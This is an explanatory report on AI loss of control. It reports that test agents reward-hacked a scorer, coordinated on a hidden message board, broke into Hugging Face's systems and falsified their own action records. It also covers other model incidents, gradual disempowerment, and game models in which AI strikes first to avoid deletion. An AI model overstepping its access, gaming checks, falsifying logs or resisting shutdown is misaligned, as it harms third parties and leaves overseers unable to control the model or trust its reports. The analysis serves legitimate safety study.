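OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent used the message board. The agents on the board divided up the work,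 and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

It took OpenAI a long time to understand what was going on:

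| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service |
| 5–8 July | Security staff rebuild the service, which also clears the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in new test runs set up another message board |
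| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

The alert came eight days after the break-in began and 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using it in May. The responders fixed the security flaws they knew about, but agents were exchanging messages again on the day the rebuilt service was ready. People can only correct a problem they have recognised, so this is a serious weakness in the company's control loop.

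Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its systems, and reported it to the police, before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Many of the agents' runs also ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Inside OpenAI's network, agents continued until staff began shutting down the tests on 19 July. OpenAI doesn't report that any of them resisted the shutdown.

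### What the agents were trying to do

Neither OpenAI nor METR concluded that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary cause of the attack was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, in this case by looking for solutions online. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

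The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read a published description of the test and believed the scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way, so they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier without breaking into Hugging Face.

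OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training procedure rewarded them for this behaviour, though nobody at OpenAI had chosen it.

The absence of malice is only slightly reassuring, because some agents recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". Their refusal didn't protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of others were willing to take part.

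The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, hoping to fool the scorer. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. These did little damage, but people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done, and they can't trust records that the agent can change.

METR's findings have limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week, and had to delegate much of their reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and into whether the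 developer's remedies would work.

### Other incidents

At least one similar incident came before the Hugging Face attack. In December 2025, according to Hindustan Times, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections to outside computers.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during security tests:

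- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

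The first case is unusual because the model apparently tried to stop. Designers also need to give an agent a safe way to stop a task that has gone wrong.

OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another case from a few weeks earlier. After a reset of its context (the text a model is working from), an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised person, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training meant to help models resist hidden instructions from attackers caused this behaviour.

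### Were these losses of control?

All these incidents are at most deviations, the lowest level on a scale that rises to bounded and then strict loss of control. None of the published accounts suggests damage close to $1.4 billion, the threshold for a bounded loss. People contained the Hugging Face attack within days of its start, and the email scripts caused no harm.

But the severity of an incident is separate from whether anyone had control at the time. Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. In his view, OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. One of the three investigators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

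On a milder reading, people set up some tests badly, then discovered the problem and ended it. Anthropic's models had internet access only by mistake. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

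OpenAI's figures may be too favourable because they come from tests it ran after improving its monitoring with this incident in mind. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven, although those seven would have had far fewer helpers.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may overlook the test's design and managers' decisions, which would help the company defend itself. Their argument has practical consequences because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident.

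The two readings are mostly compatible. A company that leaves its monitoring off is responsible for the result, but it has still lost control of its agents if they take over its servers without its knowledge. The milder reading gives good reason to think that better practice would prevent many such incidents, but it is less reassuring about more capable systems. Two leading developers made basic mistakes in the same few months, so nobody can assume that developers will follow good practice. The agents were also easy to stop once people noticed them, perhaps because they were only trying to get a passing score. Agents with longer-term goals would have had more reason to hide or resist.

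### Counting reports

The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, also tracks incidents among ordinary users. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), it recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double June's total, and more than 1,600 in 2026 by late August. In some, AI systems allegedly impersonated the people in charge of them or imitated a user's writing style to give themselves consent. Most incidents caused no significant harm, but the researchers say a growing proportion show more serious signs of deception.

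The Observatory collects incidents that people report publicly on the social media site X, and its researchers say this gives only a partial picture. The count leaves out incidents that users don't post there or that companies keep to themselves. OpenAI's message board, for example, would not have appeared in May because only OpenAI staff knew about it. Some posts may also be mistaken or exaggerated.

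The count also can't be converted into a rate, because the Observatory's posts don't show how many agents were in use or how many tasks they performed. Reports can rise because people use more agents or pay more attention to incidents. If users post about one incident in 100 in June and one in 50 in July, the number of reports doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July may have had some effect of this kind, but it can't explain the earlier peak. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks the reports, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only slightly more than the 10.5 a day it counted in March. The figures are good evidence that agents quite often ignore instructions in ordinary use, but weak evidence that any given agent is becoming more likely to do so.

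### Grading the experiments

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers know how many times they ran each test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025, looking for evidence of eight properties that earlier writers had linked to loss of control. They considered only cases in which an AI system actively seeks power, so their results don't cover passive loss of control.

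Some studies covered several properties, which gave 25 assessments in all. For each one, three of the researchers independently asked:

- Does the test measure the property it claims to measure? A model that recognises a published test may have memorised it, for instance, rather than worked out its situation.
- Does the test cover the whole property, or only a narrow part?
- Would the result hold outside the experiment?

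They marked each answer as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence *speculative*. If most of the marks were "reasonable", the study made the property *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*, depending on what it had found. If most were "cautionary", the property was only *weakly* plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property, and checked how far the result depended on how strictly they had marked:

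| Property | Studies | Judgement | With stricter marking | With more lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
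| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

One of the reward-hacking studies shows why the marks were low. Models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on sometimes went on to change how their own reward was calculated, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training didn't eliminate this behaviour. But it happened less than 1 per cent of the time, and only after artificial training that developers might never use.

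Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. The rating also requires fairly little evidence. They gave it to goal misgeneralisation on the basis of a single study, whose results they say may reflect random or inconsistent behaviour. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but still rated no property as highly plausible.

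No study received the top mark for whether its results would hold outside the experiment. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities. For example, a fully realistic escape test would have to give the model a real chance to escape, which no responsible researcher would do.

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to such a test. The Hugging Face attack happened on real systems and nobody had written a scenario to provoke it, so although it wasn't a controlled experiment, it provides some of the evidence about reward hacking that the laboratory studies lacked. It also makes the judgement on situational awareness look out of date. By July 2026, agents knew which test they were taking and were reasoning about its scorer, even if they were wrong about how it worked.

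### What the UN panel says science cannot guarantee

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, before the attack. The panel says there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In a United Nations press release the same day, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said more broadly that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

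The panel's second publication, on 21 September, was a short brief about the Hugging Face incident. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that stopping this incident is "no assurance" that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. Bengio named three conditions that came together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These are close to the state of vulnerability and the catalyst that Stix and colleagues describe.

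The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The July incident arguably qualifies, because OpenAI's restrictions failed to constrain its agents for 11 days. It wouldn't qualify under the International AI Safety Report's definition, since OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost once it knew there was a problem.

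The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but it is more worried about how developers train agents. The reason, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, is that making a system more competent can often reduce ordinary errors but may make matters worse if the system is pursuing the wrong goal. A weaker agent given an impossible hacking task, for example, would simply have failed it.

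*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, according to the panel's web page. The lack of a guarantee against losing control doesn't show that the risk is high. Airlines can't guarantee a safe flight, but passengers can know that the risk is very low because airlines count flights as well as accidents. The incidents and reports of 2026 don't allow a similar calculation for AI agents.

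## Can people lose control without any AI taking it?

In the incidents of 2026, AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. But people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The term refers to a passive loss of control across a whole civilisation, in which people's influence over the economy, culture and government slowly declines until they can't get it back.

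Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture needs people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for people matters more than this deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has been present in every society so far.

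If AI systems can do the work and the thinking more cheaply than people, people are needed less. There is a small early example in culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users posted about Sydney online, and the posts became training data. Later models from other companies could fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character now spreads partly through AI systems.

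### A government that doesn't live on wages

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on wages. Its training colleges cost £1 billion a year, and without them wages would be 2 per cent lower. Closing them would save £1 billion but lose £1.6 billion in tax, so even a minister who cared only about revenue would keep them open.

AI systems then take over most of the work. The government now raises £150 billion, of which £140 billion comes from taxes on AI companies' profits and £10 billion from taxes on wages. Closing the colleges would cost it £0.2 billion in tax and save it £1 billion. If it spent that £1 billion on power lines for data centres and AI profits rose by 1 per cent, it would gain £1.4 billion in tax. The minister may still keep the colleges open because voters like them, but no longer has a financial reason to.

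Political scientists have studied something similar in *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments listen less to people whose money they don't need.

Changes in one system then speed up changes in the others. When people lose their wages, the government pays them an income. This solves the economic problem, but it makes people depend on a state that no longer needs them. The AI companies, which now pay nearly all the taxes, can lobby for laws that suit them and fund campaigns to make those laws popular. The tobacco industry did both for decades with far less money at stake. And if AI systems also replace police officers and civil servants, the government loses the people who might have refused an unjust order.

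Two facts count against this argument. Pensioners earn little in wages, yet governments in many democracies treat them well because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and pensioners live among officials, judges and soldiers who would object if someone cancelled an election. These cases show that institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's work and taxes, but not what would happen if it hardly depended on them at all.

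### Three forms of disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that people might lose power to or over:

- **Domination:** someone has illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but the players consent to it and benefit from it.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships.
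- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales applies these terms to AI systems that seize power, and concludes that the most radical forms would require those systems to become extremely powerful. He mentions that people could also lose control if AI makes the world too complex for them to understand and shape, but he sets that possibility aside.

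His terms also fit the gradual case. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. This is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and rapid growth could hide it. In their more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which adds incapacitation. Domination doesn't require an AI ruler. For example, a government could dominate its citizens if it could stop anyone's income and needed nothing from them in return.

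People can be dependent without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki call people permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. By that standard, citizens who live on payments from AI profits still have power if they can vote the government out and change the payments.

### Losing control to ordinary software

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control because of AI systems far below superintelligence. They use "loss of control" more broadly than most policy documents do, to mean any failure to meet one of the four requirements of control, even a brief one that people can repair.

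A person's everyday goals can stop serving their deeper ones. Suppose a man wants to live in a fair and peaceful society, and a recommendation system keeps showing him extremist videos. He may leave his job and join a violent group without giving up that wish. He still sets goals and achieves them, but they now work against what he most wants.

A control loop fails if its sensing is distorted. Some organisations have replaced opinion polls with AI simulations of voters, which were less accurate according to a report cited by Chin and colleagues. A party that relied on such a simulation could focus its campaign on the wrong towns and not find out until election day.

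Requisite variety can fail because people lose skills, or because more material arrives than an institution can process. Courts face the second problem, since AI makes fake evidence easy to produce while checking it still takes a lot of work. Similarly, a large online archive received so many low-quality papers that in 2025 it stopped considering computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. The rule restored some control by reducing the number of papers, but it also delayed honest authors.

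Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch officials used an algorithm to flag benefit claimants as high-risk. Its scores discriminated against some groups, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. This was an alignment failure in which the state lost control of its effort to catch people who were cheating.

These failures support the claim that fairly simple AI can weaken control. But they are weak evidence that the loss will become permanent, because people noticed most of them and could do something about them.

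### What researchers have measured

The best evidence of skill loss comes from experiments in which people use AI and then have to manage without it. Liu and colleagues (2026), whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, ran three randomised trials with fraction problems and reading-comprehension passages. Some participants had an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. On the fractions test, these participants solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant, and they gave up more often. Because the trials were randomised, the assistant very probably caused the difference. But a test straight after losing an assistant may measure surprise or reduced effort as well as lost skill, and it can't show how long the effect lasts.

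Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics had the aid, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the months after it was introduced, they found adenomas in only 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else that changed in those months, such as the doctors' workload, may explain part of the fall.

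Skill loss also depends on how people use AI. Randazzo and colleagues (2025) found that management consultants who delegated selected tasks to AI but kept the judgement for themselves became better at their own field. Consultants who handed over both the analysis and the judgement worked quickly but learned nothing new.

People now delegate personal decisions to AI too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, such as messages to a partner, and users appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In the data from users' feedback, conversations with the potential for such distortion became more common over time, though the researchers couldn't tell why. If each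 of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, and one in 10,000 of those conversations was severe, there would be more than 80,000 severe cases a week.

All these studies measure what happens to individuals. They don't show whether voters or governments are losing influence over the larger systems, which is the central claim of gradual disempowerment.

### Would firms keep control anyway?

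The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI because they regard it as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They think AI will spread through the economy over decades. They also think that firms will supervise it because systems they can't control make expensive mistakes, and that regulators will penalise firms that don't. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which also redefined nearly all work.

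The payments company Klarna gives this view some support. It reported that in the first month its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations, did the work of 700 people and resolved routine queries in under two minutes instead of eleven. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company started hiring again. Klarna had a commercial reason to correct its mistake and could still find people to hire. Skilled people may become harder to find. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace.

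Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose business to firms that hand more over to AI. Whether this happens depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose an AI system gets one insurance claim in 100 wrong and each mistake costs the insurer £200. Mistakes then cost an average of £2 per claim. If checking every claim catches all the mistakes but costs £5 per claim, an insurer that stops checking saves £3 per claim and can undercut rivals that still check. If a regulator raises the cost of each mistake to £1,000, mistakes cost an average of £10 per claim and checking pays for itself.

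Insurers could also check only the riskiest tenth of claims, which would cost 50p per claim on average. If this caught 60 per cent of the mistakes, it would save £1.20 even without the regulator. So competition probably won't eliminate supervision, but it will tend to reduce it to the level that suits the firm, which may be well below what suits its customers.

This argument about mistakes doesn't address the main worry, which is that profit and liability can keep firms in control of their AI systems while citizens lose influence over their government. The government in the example lost its reason to fund colleges because AI systems worked well, and no insurer pays for that loss.

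Jobs supervising AI may also be temporary. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move to others, but a sufficiently capable AI could take over the supervising too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from gradual effects, since a technology can spread slowly at first and still be unlike any before it. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better at many jobs, firms and governments would still need them.

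*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection, that handing decisions to AI could be good. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might govern better and give them more of what they want. This is a fair point about the quality of decisions, but people would still need a way to take decisions back if the AI turned out to be less well aligned than they thought, just as someone who lets an adviser manage her savings can dismiss the adviser.

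The same critic guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe than extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI, partly because people could deal with the problems as they appear, as Klarna and many others have done. However, the early signs may be encouraging. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall would by then depend much less on the people asking it to act. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) want preparation to start now. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, so that people could see their influence shrinking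 while their wages were still rising.

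## Could people and AI systems live in a stable balance that neither side controls?

Some writers think people should aim for a relationship with highly capable AI systems like the one between a delivery company and its drivers, instead of trying to command them. The drivers sometimes strike, which may stop every van for a week, but they usually return to work on terms that both sides accept, because each side gains from the arrangement and can hurt the other by leaving it.

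Such a relationship is *stable* if it returns, after a disturbance, to terms that both sides accept. A prison can return to order after a riot, but it isn't stable in this sense because the prisoners don't accept the terms. A truce that both armies welcome isn't stable either if one stray shot would end it. The company and its drivers have a stable relationship partly because of *mutualism*: each is better off than it would be without the other. Each also has *leverage*, the ability to withhold something the other needs or to harm it. Anyone who proposes a similar balance with AI has to explain where the mutualism and leverage would come from.

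### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law gives people and AI strong reasons to attack each other. Their argument concerns AI systems that plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and might win a fight with people but could also lose. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company would want to do this even to a fairly well-behaved system, because one whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system would expect this and have a reason to resist. The company would get most of the benefit of replacing it, while the danger of retaliation would fall on anyone who might take the company's side.

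Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, people and AI. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are invented, and what matters is how they compare:

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

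If AI leaves people alone, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same is true for AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threats of punishment wouldn't help, because an AI system that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose. A law against deleting AI systems might work better. People could still make the systems work for them but would have to treat them somewhat better. In the model, AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys, and people get 3,500. But people are safe only while they exploit AI. If they were kinder and left it alone, it would get 5,000 by attacking them.

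The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack in the original game earns 3,999 instead of 5,000. AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AI to leaving it alone, so they need more than 4,000 between them. Whatever the law gives AI also comes out of people's share, so AI would doubt that people would keep their promise, especially if people feared that AI would soon be stronger than they were.

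### Rights that turn conflict into trade

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or what they own. Companies already have these rights. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it likes. Both sides would gain, because each values what it gets more than what it gives up.

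In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Neither side has to like the other or share its goals.

This sum values a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this simplification and say that correcting it would generally only mean that more deals were needed. That isn't quite right, because the gains from trade must also come quickly. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that trade will end for some unrelated reason. Future trade is then worth about 20 times the yearly gain, so it is worth more than 5,000 only if the two sides make at least 84 deals a year. At 50 deals a year it is worth about 3,000, however long they plan to continue.

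Trade also doesn't remove the danger that fear will start a war. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so it still attacks. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and one side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *p*. Trading is worth 6,000*p* on average, while attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better only if *p* is above one half. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 instead, *p* only has to be above one sixth.

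Suppose a false alarm cuts each side's confidence in the other from 90 to 40 per cent. If trade is worth 6,000, both sides attack. If it is worth 10,000, they keep trading, and their confidence can recover. So whether the peace is stable depends on how much trade is worth and how much confidence is left after a false alarm.

Salib and Goldstein think the law can help people and AI systems trust each other, because each side can follow known rules, expecting the other to do the same. They also think some further rights would make AI more dangerous. A right to privacy would make it harder for people to judge how strong AI is, and rivals who misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight. Rights to self-improvement or unlimited copying could upset the balance very quickly.

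Some evidence suggests that trade keeps the peace between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners.

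A more basic assumption is that people have something useful to offer AI systems. At first this could be computing power, since people own the computers, and later it might be labour. Even an AI system that was better than people at every task might pay them to maintain its servers, if that freed scarce chips for work that served its goals better. It would not have this reason to pay them if energy were the scarce resource instead, because people need energy to live.

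Property would give AI systems something to lose, so fines could deter them as they deter companies. But it would also give them money, which AI-run businesses could use to outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without breaking any contracts. That wouldn't count as a failure in the game, because nobody attacks.

### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader case for law in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law kept theft and violence in check. They wouldn't care much how its citizens answered surveys about their values. Hanson thought people should judge future robots the same way, welcoming capable, law-abiding ones and tolerating a wide range of values.

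This proposal is attractive because courts can judge conduct without determining what an AI system ultimately wants. It works best if AI systems also need the law to deal with one another, because a system that robbed people would then weaken rules that other systems relied on. But a legal order can protect some groups and exclude others. Before the American Civil War, courts in the South enforced contracts between slave owners while treating enslaved people as property. AI systems might similarly enforce strict laws among themselves that give people no rights.

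Much therefore depends on who makes the law. Kolt expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as use it, and notes that they can already draft legislation and interpret contracts. He thinks people and AI agents may reshape the legal order together. Hanson himself acknowledged that newcomers with votes might overturn the laws under which the existing residents prosper, and AI systems might be able to do so without votes if they came to do most of the legal work.

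### A political problem

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in *The Problem of Superintelligence: Political, Not Technological* (2019) that most writers on superintelligence were wrong to focus on how to control what the machine would do. He thought this focus relied on doubtful assumptions about intelligent agents, such as that designers could permanently fix a machine's ultimate goal. He expected the real problem to be how to live peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side is vulnerable to the other. He added that attempts at control might cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. Salib and Goldstein's first game shows how this could happen, since an AI system that expects people to shut it down has a reason to strike first.

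Totschnig seems right that peace between parties who can hurt each other is a political achievement, but political problems often have technical parts. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union depended on satellites that let each side count the other's missile launchers. An agreement with an AI system would likewise need some way to check that the system was keeping it.

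People would have little leverage in negotiations with an AI system if they could not switch it off or isolate it. But their ability to do so may also be a threat that gives the system a reason to act first. Unlike diplomats, people have the advantage of designing the other party, at least to begin with, so it would be odd to give up trying to build a trustworthy AI system just because they will have to negotiate with it.

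### A model borrowed from ecology

In nature, mutualism is usually conditional. Soybean plants house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, but if the bacteria in a root nodule stop supplying it, the plant reduces that nodule's oxygen supply. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a similarly conditional partnership between people and AI, in which institutions keep either side from exploiting the other.

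His mathematical model has three layers. The physical layer covers resources, the psychological layer covers trust, and the social layer covers legitimacy. Each person and each AI system has a number for its condition in each layer, and each AI system has another for how freely it develops. People and AI systems benefit each other more when what one side supplies matches what the other needs. All the numbers, written together as *x*, change at the rate

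*b* − *Ax* − ν*x*³.

Here *b* is support from outside, and the last term prevents unlimited growth. *A* is the balance between restraint and mutual benefit. It increases with governance, penalties for conflict and each layer's own tendency to settle down, and decreases with mutual benefit.

Chakraborty proves that if the weakest restraint on the system is stronger than the strongest push from mutual benefit, the system has only one resting point and always returns to it. Mutual benefit is the purpose of the partnership, but in the model, people and AI systems that help each other grow can also drive each other away from balance.

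In a version with a single number, *x*, the rate of change is 2 − *x* − *x*³ when *b* is 2 and *A* and ν are both 1. This rate is zero when *x* is 1. If a disturbance pushes *x* up to 1.5, it falls back toward 1, and if one pushes it down to 0.5, it rises back toward 1. If there is no outside support and mutual benefit outweighs restraint, so that *b* is 0 and *A* is −1, with ν still 1, *x* has two stable resting points, 1 and −1. A large enough disturbance can then move *x* from the good point, 1, to the bad one, −1.

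More governance always makes Chakraborty's stability condition easier to meet, but a stable state can be a poor one. If *A* rises from 1 to 9 in the first example, *x* still returns after every disturbance, but it now settles at about 0.22 instead of 1. The theorems therefore don't show that too much governance fails. That result comes from a simpler simulation, which follows the condition of people, the development of AI, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict:

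| Governance | Coexistence score | AI domination score | Conflict score | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 | 23.2 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 | 41.4 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 | 67.8 |

Without governance, AI came to dominate. Too much governance prevented this, but also kept AI from developing enough to be of much use. In a separate set of tests, the system without governance seemed to recover quickly from shocks, but it returned to its usual state of high conflict. The outcome also depended on the initial levels of AI development and governance. Of the 1,225 combinations Chakraborty tried, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a lasting state of little benefit. AI usually came to dominate when it was already highly developed at the start.

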